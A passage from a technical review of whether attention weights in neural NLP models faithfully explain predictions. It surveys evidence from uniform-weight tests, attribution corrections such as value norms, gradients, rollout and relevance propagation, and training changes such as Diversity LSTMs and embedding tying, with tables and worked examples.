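| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| Translation (News Commentary) | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

Across four single-text datasets and two architectures, training with uniform attention weights lowered scores by an average of about 0.5 percentage points. On text pairs and translation, it lowered them by about half.

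The last column complicates the argument from the uniform-weight test. When Vashishth and colleagues imposed uniform weights on the IMDB classifier after training, it lost 6.3 points, compared with only 0.8 when the model could adapt to them. So a model can do the task almost as well with uniform weights, but this trained network depends on the weights it learned. The larger loss also matters because an explanation describes a particular network, although some of that loss may come from forcing unfamiliar weights on layers that had adjusted to the learned ones.

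The paper does not discuss the cause of the collapse on SNLI. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but its context vector contains only value vectors from the first sentence. The second sentence affects the output only through the attention weights. Making the weights uniform removes that effect, and 33.9% is about what guessing among three classes would achieve. Attention is essential here, but the result does not show that the highest-weighted words are the most important. Jain and Wallace's correlations suggest caution about that conclusion. On bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories, the average Kendall's τ between attention and gradients was between 0.17 and 0.30, lower than the 0.37 for IMDB, even though attention is far more necessary on bAbI.

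Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. For the original weights, the annotators said yes in 84% of IMDB samples and 98.5% of bAbI samples. Shuffling the weights reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 84% on IMDB and from 98% to 24% on bAbI. The annotators' answers measure plausibility, and the IMDB result shows that attention weights can look plausible even when the model can mostly do without them.

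The gate argument does not cover transformers, in which every token has its own query. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in BERT's layers, performance fell substantially even on single texts. But later work on transformers also found large differences between tasks. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights of pretrained transformers with constant ones, averaged over many inputs. The average relative drop in performance across six tasks was only 8%, though the better models lost more. Constant weights cannot explain any one prediction, so much of these models' performance did not depend on the input-specific weights that a heatmap displays.

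Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained transformers in which a fixed random matrix mixes information between positions. These models classified Yelp reviews slightly more accurately than standard transformers (92.56% against 90.55%), but scored only 11.24% on looking up a value in a list of key–value pairs, where standard transformers scored 100%. Another variant kept its query and key matrices at their random initial values but still computed attention weights from each input, and it scored 97.01% on the lookup task. Retrieval therefore requires attention weights that depend on the input, but the query and key matrices don't have to be learned.

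Even within translation, the role of attention varies from word to word. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) altered the attention of a German–English system and found that it still produced 68% of the function words, such as articles and prepositions, but only 21% of the content words. An attention map might therefore help explain why the system wrote a particular noun but do little to explain the "the" before it.

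### What counts as an explanation

The two sides now agree that trained networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights, at least on some classification tasks. They still disagree about what this implies, partly because they mean different things by "explanation".

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish several of these senses. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, defines explainability as a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of a decision. By that definition, an attention map can be a valid explanation even if others exist, and only human judges can say whether it is good enough. Jain and Wallace want to know which inputs were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness is a well-defined requirement under this stricter meaning, and they built their imitators to test it properly. In a plain-language summary, AIhub's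 *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they caution against drawing one conclusion for all cases.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to two assumptions about faithfulness. Jain and Wallace's search relies on the assumption that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so a faithful method should explain those decisions similarly. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions also share a reasoning process. This second assumption is doubtful for neural networks, because an imitator is a different network with its own encoder and may reach the same answers in a different way. Its attention map and the base model's could then disagree and both be faithful. Training an imitator avoids the problem of detached weights, but it cannot show that the original map misdescribes the original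 model.

*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) draws on philosophy of science to argue that the debate treats attention weights as causes of the output, although nobody can isolate their effect from that of the other components. In Bibal and colleagues' summary, attention weights alone cannot give a causal explanation, but they might contribute to other kinds, such as mathematical or structural ones. This objection would apply equally to translation and film reviews.

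Bibal and colleagues' survey places Vashishth and colleagues among those who think the answer depends on the task, along with researchers who found attention heads in BERT and GPT-2 that follow grammatical relations. Those findings describe a model's general behaviour, but most of the debate concerns single predictions. Another group criticises the tests. In this group, Michael Neely and colleagues found only slight agreement among established attribution methods and concluded that agreement with them is a poor criterion for judging attention. If they are right, the correlation results that both Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted are much weaker evidence about whether attention is faithful.

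Some researchers judge an explanation by how much it helps its users. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) randomly assigned 180 people to nine groups and showed them a bird image classifier's predictions. Five groups also saw heatmaps, three saw explanations based on concepts or on contrasts with other outcomes, and one saw no explanation. Akula and Zhu then measured how well people could tell when the classifier would be right (justified positive trust) and when it would be wrong (justified negative trust), and combined the two into a reliance score. The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. They also rated the usefulness of their explanations at 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 in the three groups that saw other explanations.

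Akula and Zhu's study assumes faithfulness and measures trust and reliance. Despite its title, it does not test attention weights. The classifier, VGG-16, has no attention module, and the heatmaps came from attribution methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. The results suggest that people may gain little from a heatmap even when it is faithful, which is a problem for attribution methods generally.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova ask why anyone should use attention as an explanation when other attribution methods exist for that purpose. Bibal and colleagues reply that networks already learn attention weights to improve their performance, so it would be convenient if those weights could also explain the predictions. They add that the debate has already prompted attempts to make the weights do so.

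## The case for correcting the weights instead of the network

A raw attention weight is one factor in a longer calculation, and anyone with access to a trained network can read off the other factors. Some researchers therefore leave the network unchanged and correct the weights, combining each one with parts of the computation that an ordinary attention map omits, such as the value vectors, the residual connections or the later layers. On this view, much of the evidence against attention comes from reading only part of the calculation. Most of these corrections work on existing models without retraining, so they don't reduce the model's accuracy.

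### What each token contributes

The output of the three-token classifier is a sum of three products, so it splits exactly into one contribution per token.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Effect per unit of weight, $\theta \cdot v_j$ | −1 | +4 | +1 |
| Contribution, $\alpha_j (\theta \cdot v_j)$ | −0.665 | +0.980 | +0.090 |
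| Output without the token | 3.19 | −0.76 | 0.35 |

The contributions add up to the output, which is about 0.40. The first token gets two thirds of the attention but lowers the output, and nearly all the support for the answer comes from the second token. An ordinary attention map cannot show that the two tokens have opposite effects, because softmax weights are never negative.

A token's contribution differs from the effect of removing it. Without the first token, the other two weights roughly triple, and the output rises by 2.79, about four times the size of the token's contribution. If $y$ is the original output and $y_{-j}$ is the output after removing position $j$ and rescaling the other weights,

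$$y - y_{-j} = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_j}\,(\theta \cdot v_j - y)$$

The sign of this effect depends on whether $\theta \cdot v_j$ is above the current output, while the sign of the contribution depends on whether $\theta \cdot v_j$ is above zero, so the two signs can disagree. If the third token had an effect of +0.2 per unit instead of +1, it would contribute +0.018, but removing it would raise the output by about 0.01.

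An experimenter could instead set a token's value vector to zero and leave the other tokens' weights unchanged. The output would then change by exactly the token's contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, including what it means for a feature to be absent. The choice matters because several of the corrections estimate a token's contribution, while most of the tests used to judge them measure the effect of removing it.

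### Value norms

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) multiplies each weight by the length, or norm, of the vector it applies to. The score for position $j$ is $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$, where $f$ is the head's linear transformation. A large weight on a very short vector adds little to the head's output, so it gets a low score.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the correction on BERT-base with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the vectors' lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. The correction made the greatest difference for the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment. Earlier researchers had found that this token receives very large weights, but that changing them hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation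 of −0.69), so the products of the two are small. The tendency was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and almost absent for ordinary words (−0.06). They conclude that a head attends to the separator when it has no information to collect.

The lengths also contained information that the weights did not. Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06). BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors.

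Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German–English translation system to match each English word to a German one, then compared the pairs with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8 with weights to 25.0 with norms. The standard alignment program fast_align scored 28.4. Agreement with human alignments is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. The evidence from BERT is more relevant because it explains why large weights on the separator had so little effect.

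Norm-based scores, however, omit the sign of a token's contribution. If the value vectors in the three-token example were single numbers, the scores would be 0.665, 0.980 and 0.090. They would correctly rank the second token first, but a reader would still mistake the first token for supporting evidence. A high score also does not guarantee any effect on the prediction, because a long vector may point in a direction that the output layer ignores.

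### Attention times gradient

Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight restores the sign. It also takes account of the layers above the attention module, which value norms leave out. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, derive this product from a first-order Taylor approximation. If $g$ is the part of the network that turns an attention matrix $A$ into the score for a class, then

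$$g(A) \approx \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Each term estimates what one weight adds to the output. In the three-token classifier, the gradient for position $j$ is $\theta \cdot v_j$, so multiplying it by the weight gives the exact contribution. In a deeper network, the estimate is accurate only if the output changes almost linearly as the weights shrink to zero.

Some versions, including the one Eggen and colleagues use, set negative gradients to zero before multiplying. The three tokens would then score 0, 0.980 and 0.090. The first token would disappear from the map, so readers could not see that it opposes the answer.

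### Following attention through the layers

The corrections so far apply to one attention module at a time. Attention rollout traces information through a whole stack of layers by multiplying Abnar and Zuidema's averages of the attention and identity matrices:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I\right) \tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Suppose that in the first layer, position 1 attends only to itself and position 2 gives 80% of its attention to word 1. In the second layer, position 1 gives 90% of its attention to position 2 and the rest to itself. The second layer's map makes word 2 look most important. Multiplying the raw weights across both layers gives word 1 a share of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, and rollout, which also accounts for residual connections, gives it 0.73.

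Rollout accounts for how attention mixes information across layers, but it still omits the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that rollout scores in BERT-base had correlations with leave-one-out effects of only 0.08 on film-review sentences and 0.04 on full reviews. Rollout's performance on image classifiers also varies widely with the backbone.

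Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, covers the whole computation. It starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing the relevance of each unit among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and parameters $W_{ij}$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of the inputs should add up to the output.

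Attention complicates this because it multiplies the weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. CP-LRP (2022), by Ameen Ali and colleagues, treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the value vectors. In the three-token example, this gives the contributions in the table above. AttnLRP (2024), by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance equally between the value vectors and the weights, then passes the weights' half back through softmax to the queries and keys. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf (2021) instead multiply the relevance of each head's weights by the gradients of those weights and combine the results across layers. Their second method from that year uses the attention weights in place of relevance.

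### Testing the direction of an explanation

Liu and colleagues used their violation test to compare most of these corrections. They remove the input $x^*$ with the strongest explanation score $w(x^*)$ and measure the change in the model's confidence in its predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A violation occurs when $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Raw attention fails the test in the three-token example because removing the most attended token raises the output.

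The experiments covered nine datasets and six tasks: sentiment, topics, paraphrases, sentence pairs, questions about short stories and questions about images. Four text models combined an LSTM or a convolutional network with additive or dot-product attention. Two models without transformer layers and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered the questions about images. Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods, including two that do not use attention weights. Of these two, input times gradient multiplies each input by its gradient, and Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

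Attention times gradient was compared with versions that kept only the sign or only the size of the gradient, to find out why it did well. Each figure is the share of predictions with a violation.

| Explanation score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
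| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The two partial versions help in different ways. In the three-token example, keeping only the sign leaves the first token with the strongest score but correctly marks it as opposing evidence. Keeping only the size gives the second token the strongest score, which is correctly positive. On AG News, keeping only the size removed most of the violations, even though it cannot produce negative scores. Raw attention therefore fails both because it ranks the wrong input first and because it cannot express opposition.

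The averages over all models and datasets are less favourable to the corrections. Higher comprehensiveness is better.

| Method | Violations, models without transformer layers | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Attention × value norm | 0.244 | 0.423 | 0.146 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 0.069 | 0.287 | 0.127 |
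| Input × gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 | 0.090 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Relevance propagation, last layer | – | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Rollout | – | 0.434 | 0.073 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers (Chefer) | – | 0.265 | 0.194 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers (Chefer) | – | 0.212 | 0.318 |

In the two transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores at identifying an input that supported the prediction. Even the best correction was wrong for about one prediction in five. Liu and colleagues suspected depth was the cause, so they added non-linear layers to the four text models and tested them on Yelp and SST. Violations increased with the number of layers for almost every method. This is consistent with the Taylor approximation, which can become less accurate as more non-linear layers separate the weights from the output.

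Standard measures of faithfulness did not detect the problem. When Liu and colleagues grouped predictions by how often they produced violations, the groups had nearly the same sufficiency, comprehensiveness and rank correlation. These measures remove or compare many inputs at once, so an error about the top-ranked input changes the score little. In one image model, attention weights often correlated closely with the size of each region's effect, even though the most attended regions reduced the model's confidence.

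The test has its own weaknesses. It examines only one input per prediction and counts a tiny effect in the wrong direction as heavily as a large one. It also assumes that an attention weight indicates support for the prediction, as most readers do when they see a highlighted word. If a weight indicates only importance, the violations are a fault of that interpretation and not of the weights. The low violation rates of attention times gradient in shallow models are unsurprising, since the gradient already measures how the output responds to each weight. The transformer results are the harder test, and the advantage there is smaller but still large.

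### Errors in the backward pass

Gradients and relevance propagation both work backwards through the network, and later research has found errors in how they do so. You et al. start with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP's rule for multiplication divides relevance equally between two factors. If a program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. Both programs compute the same function, and setting any one of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by 24.

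The same problem appeared in a trained network. You et al. built two image classifiers with identical parameters and softmax-free attention, which allowed each to multiply the matrices in a different order. The outputs were the same, but AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at only 0.79. Neither set of scores correlated much with leave-one-out effects (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out effects, so consistency between equivalent networks does not guarantee faithfulness.

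Softmax introduces another error. AttnLRP uses a linear approximation to pass relevance from the weights back to the scores:

$$R_{s_j} = s_j \left( R_{\alpha_j} - \alpha_j \sum_i R_{\alpha_i} \right)$$

Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged but changes the relevance the scores receive. In the three-token example, where the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the second score receives a relevance of 0.44. If the scores were 3, 2 and 1, the weights and prediction would be the same, but the second score would receive 0.88. Another reason for doubt, given by You et al., is that a linear approximation can miss the large effect of removing a token.

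One study tested the softmax step by comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which skips it. In BERT-base, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out effects on SST was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB the two were nearly equal (0.26 and 0.25). Skipping softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. AttnLRP, though, separated important from unimportant words slightly better on SST when words were removed in order of relevance. The study covers only BERT and a small artificial network.

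Skipping softmax also has a drawback, because CP-LRP then explains how the network used its attention weights but not what determined them. In Vashishth and colleagues' sentence-pair model, for example, CP-LRP would give no relevance to the second sentence, which affects the output only through the weights. Decomposing the output into contributions has the same limitation.

In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) trace the errors of gradient-based methods to particular operations. They want the products of inputs and their gradients, plus the products of bias terms and their gradients, to add up to the output. This holds for classical convolutional networks, but it fails when a network multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For example, the function $x \times x$ equals 9 at $x = 3$ and its gradient is 6, so input times gradient gives 18, twice the output.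 Attention causes similar double counting because it multiplies attention weights by values.

Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. It rescales a vector to a standard size, so making the input 10% larger hardly changes the result. The gradient along the input's direction is therefore almost zero, so input times gradient sums to almost zero, however much the layer's output matters.

LibraGrad corrects these errors by changing only the backward calculation, so the predictions stay the same. It treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants, and halves the gradients where two branches multiply each other. Mehri and colleagues removed the corrections one at a time in an image model, EVA2-S, and measured how quickly accuracy fell as they hid the highest-ranked parts of each image. The score, where higher is better, was 71.7 with every correction and 48.0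 with none. It was 65.2 without the attention correction and 49.9 without the layer-normalisation correction. Removing both gave 61.2, which is higher than removing the layer-normalisation correction alone. The effects of the two corrections therefore depend on each other, so neither figure alone measures the value of a component.

These results weaken the case for using corrected attention weights as explanations. On ImageNet photographs, LibraGrad raised the score of FullGrad+, a general gradient method that makes no special use of attention weights, from 44.2 to 63.1. With the same corrections, the best method that combined attention weights with gradients over all layers, without using input gradients, reached 61.6. Raw attention scored 44.6. Mehri and colleagues also improved explanations of MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention. They conclude that transformers may not need special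 attribution methods once gradients flow correctly. If so, the corrected weights are still useful, but someone who only wants a faithful attribution has little reason to start with them.

### Learning how to read the weights

Speed is one reason to begin with attention weights anyway, because a language model computes them while it writes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses them to predict removal effects without performing the removals. Its method, AT2, gives every attention head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a piece of text $s$ by

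$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to $s$, averaged over the words the model generates. Unlike the separate explanation modules that Ntrougkas and colleagues attach to a frozen classifier, AT2 learns only one number per head.

To learn these coefficients, the researchers ran the language model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, masking a random half of the earlier text each time. They adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining text tracked the probability of the original response. This takes about 64,000 runs but is done only once. AT2 can then explain a new response in less than half the time of a single run, if the response is already available.

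In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model, AT2 predicted removal effects better than averaged attention or gradients did. It was about as accurate as fitting a new model to each response, which needs at least 32 extra runs per response. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. In question answering over several passages, discarding the passages AT2 scored lowest improved the answers.

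Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the approach to models that reason about images. Their method, VSTREAM, predicts how much masking each region of an image would reduce the probability of a reasoning step. On Qwen3-VL-8B, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, compared with 0.40 for averaged attention and 0.71 for AttnLRP. VSTREAM took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, while AttnLRP took 2.60. Results on three other models were similar. The predictions accounted for 65% of the variation in measured effects ($R^2$). Random scores had a rank correlation of 0.31 instead of the expected value near zero, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute figures.

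The coefficients depend partly on the task. When Kang and colleagues trained VSTREAM on one type of problem and tested it on another, the correlation fell from 0.70–0.74 to 0.53–0.65. Training on a mixture of tasks restored it. The researchers used only examples that the model had answered correctly. On incorrect answers, where a user would most want a reliable explanation, the predictions became less accurate roughly a fifth of the way through the reasoning.

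AT2 and VSTREAM show that attention weights contain a good deal of information about which inputs matter. Averaging the same weights did much worse, however, so these results do not show that a raw map displays that information. The improvement also depends on having many heads. In the three-token classifier, which has only one, a positive coefficient would leave the ranking unchanged and a negative one would reverse it. Neither ranks the second token first and the third last. A head may also receive a large coefficient because its attention tends to fall on important words, even if the network uses other heads to process them. The scores then accurately predict removal effects but do not describe how the network produced its answer.

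The choice of training target matters as much as the method. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network called ExpNet to convert BERT's attention into word scores, but the targets were words that people or another language model had marked as evidence. On three tasks not seen in training, ExpNet agreed with human annotators better than 13 other methods did, with F1 scores between 0.398 and 0.473. Mihaila prefers this standard because removing words produces unnatural text and faithfulness has no ground truth. But ExpNet learned to predict what people would highlight, so if BERT reached a correct answer by relying on a word that no annotator would choose, training would teach ExpNet to leave that word out.

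## The case for changing the network so that its weights explain it

Even an exact calculation of what each value vector contributes can leave a reader unsure which words mattered, because the encoder may have spread information about the whole text across all the vectors. Some researchers therefore attribute the problem to the encoder and change the network's design or training so that the value vectors differ from one another and, in some versions, each stays close to the word it came from. This is a larger intervention than correcting the weights. It requires training a new network, and the resulting attention maps explain only that network, not the one it replaces.

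### Encoders that mix less context

Jain and Wallace provided early evidence for this view by comparing their BiLSTM classifiers with models whose encoder processes each word separately. The table shows the average Kendall's τ between attention weights and gradients.

| Task and predicted class | BiLSTM encoder | Words processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST), negative | 0.40 | 0.69 |
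| 20 Newsgroups, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), mean of three classes | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

The simple encoder does better because, with the attention weights held fixed, a word can affect the output only through its own value vector, which the network multiplies by $\alpha_t$. The gradient for that word therefore contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor. In a BiLSTM, each word affects every value vector, so its gradient depends on all the weights.

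A word can also affect the output by changing the attention weights, and holding the weights fixed leaves out this effect. Leave-one-out scores include it, and they also agreed better with attention under the simple encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

Serrano and Smith compared a classifier with a recurrent encoder that processes the whole document, one with a convolutional encoder that uses at most two neighbours on either side of a word, and one with no encoder. When they removed items in order of attention weight, decisions changed much sooner with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention order was about as good as gradient order, or better than it. They conclude that recurrent encoders spread evidence from a few informative words across many vectors.

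Some of this speed has nothing to do with attention. Most of the models without encoders also changed their decisions sooner when items were removed in random order, especially on Amazon reviews, so their decisions were easier to overturn whatever the removal order. The difference between encoders was much smaller in models that attend to sentences, perhaps because a few neighbouring sentences make up much of a short document.

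Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, found a similar pattern when they removed words from the input itself, in order of attention weight, until the decision changed. Averaged over five datasets, they had to remove 41% of the words with a word-by-word encoder, 56% with an LSTM and 59% with BERT.

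### Why similar value vectors weaken the weights

Attention weights have little effect when the value vectors resemble one another. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the resemblance with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of them all:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(v_j, \bar{v}), \qquad \bar{v} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

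A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Suppose the weights change from $\alpha_j$ to $\alpha'_j$. Both sets sum to one, so the changes sum to zero, and the context vector moves by

$$c' - c = \sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\, v_j = \sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)(v_j - \bar{v})$$

Whatever the value vectors have in common cancels out, and only their differences from the mean can move the context vector.

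The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are nearly parallel, with a conicity of 0.995. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the context vector (1, 0.08). Swapping the weights reverses the attention map but rotates the context vector by only about 9 degrees, to (1, −0.08). With the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap rotates the context vector by about 77 degrees.

Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs on a range of tasks and found average conicity between 0.43 and 0.77. These values need a baseline because conicity depends on the number of vectors. A set of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length has a conicity of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two vectors but only 0.07 for the 179 words of an average IMDB review. On IMDB, Mohankumar and colleagues report 0.69 for the trained LSTM and 0.08 for random vectors, so the trained vectors are far more alike than random ones.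 Even so, the vectors in these LSTMs are not nearly parallel, since cosines of 0.43 to 0.77 correspond to angles of roughly 65 to 40 degrees from the mean.

Conicity is also an indirect measure, because a prediction depends on the context vector only through $\theta \cdot c$. If the output layer in the example were $\theta = (0, 50)$, swapping the weights of the nearly parallel vectors would change the output from +4 to −4, but with $\theta = (1, 0)$ the output would stay at 1. The output always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers $\theta \cdot v_j$, so the weights' possible effect depends on how widely those numbers are spread. In the three-token classifier they range from −1 to +4, so changing the weights can change the answer. If an encoder mixed the tokens until the numbers were 1.2, 1.4 and 1.3, no set of weights could bring the output below 1.2.

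### Training the vectors apart

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of lowering conicity. Their Orthogonal LSTM computes each vector $\hat{h}_t$ as usual, then subtracts the part that lies along the sum $s_t$ of the earlier vectors:

$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot s_t}{s_t \cdot s_t}\, s_t, \qquad s_t = \sum_{i<t} h_i$$

The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary architecture and adds a multiple of the conicity to the training loss, so the network can still produce similar vectors when they reduce the rest of the loss by more than the added penalty. Conicity fell to between 0.04 and 0.24 in the Diversity LSTMs and to between 0.07 and 0.33 in the Orthogonal LSTMs.

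The weights then had more influence on the predictions. Shuffling them changed the output substantially in both new models, whereas the ordinary LSTM's output hardly changed on several datasets. When the researchers erased value vectors in order of attention weight, the new models' decisions generally changed much sooner than the ordinary LSTM's. Decisions changed more slowly in paraphrase detection, which the researchers attribute to the need to consider the whole sentence. In question answering, the ordinary LSTM already changed its answer quickly, because its attention tended to fall on the answer word.

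The shuffling result is weaker evidence than it appears. The Diversity LSTM's training penalises similar vectors, and dissimilar vectors make a network sensitive to shuffling, so the result partly shows that the training worked.

Comparing attention weights with other measures of importance is a more independent test. Across 14 tasks (counting three bAbI tasks separately), the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.54 in the ordinary LSTM to 0.76 in the Diversity LSTM. These are Pearson correlations, which compare the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks, so they are not comparable with Jain and Wallace's figures. The largest gain was on bAbI questions that need two facts (0.16 to 0.70). On SNLI, however, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51 even though conicity dropped from 0.56 to 0.12.

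Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a generator to find a short selection of words from which each model could still predict accurately. The Diversity LSTM raised the share of attention on these words from 35% to 62% on SST and from 28% to 76% on tweets about drug side effects. On Amazon reviews, the share rose only from 35% to 40%, while the selections grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the attention per selected word fell.

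The Diversity LSTM also reduced attention to punctuation on Yelp reviews from 28.6% to 3.1%, and annotators preferred its heatmaps in 72% of Yelp samples and 99% of the simplest bAbI questions. These results suggest that its maps are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful. An LSTM might well store a summary of a sentence at its full stop, and a map that highlights the full stop would then correctly show where the network found its information.

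Low conicity does not guarantee that a vector represents its own word. If an encoder moved every word's information one position to the right, the vectors would be just as diverse, but every attention map would be off by one word. Serrano and Smith mention earlier research in which recurrent translation networks produced such off-by-one alignments.

### Keeping each vector close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tied the encoder's vectors directly to the words they represent. They argue that a text classifier is trained only to predict the correct label, not to preserve each word's identity, so its encoder can discard or overwrite any information the label doesn't require.

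They tried four changes to a BiLSTM classifier. Two of them make the word's embedding (the vector that represents it before any context is added) part of the value vector, either by joining the two end to end or by adding them in a residual connection. The third, called tying, penalises the distance between each value vector $h_t$ and the word's embedding $e_t$:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

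where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fourth change gives the encoder a second task, in which it has to predict words that the researchers have hidden at random. The table shows F1 scores with additive attention, and how many points each network loses when its trained weights are shuffled.

| Network | SST: F1 | SST: loss | IMDB: F1 | IMDB: loss | 20 Newsgroups: F1 | 20 Newsgroups: loss |
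|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 84.2 | 5.0 | 88.3 | 13.4 | 90.9 | 14.1 |
| Embedding joined to vector | 83.7 | 4.7 | 88.3 | 14.0 | 91.3 | 28.2 |
| Tying | 83.5 | 18.0 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| Hidden-word task | 82.8 | 15.6 | 87.5 | 26.5 | 91.5 | 66.0 |

Tying made the predictions much more dependent on the weights and lowered F1 by about one point or less. The hidden-word task had less consistent effects. With dot-product attention on IMDB, it left the network slightly less sensitive to shuffling than the ordinary BiLSTM (a loss of 18.5 points, compared with 22.9).

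Joining the embedding to the vector had almost no effect on SST and IMDB. Tutek and Šnajder say that residual connections behaved similarly, even though they preserved the most information about individual words. On SST, the estimated information shared between embeddings and value vectors was 2.32 for the ordinary network, 4.87 with tying and 5.06 with residual connections. Preserving a word's identity is therefore not enough, because if a vector also contains a summary of the whole text, the classifier can use the summary instead of the word.

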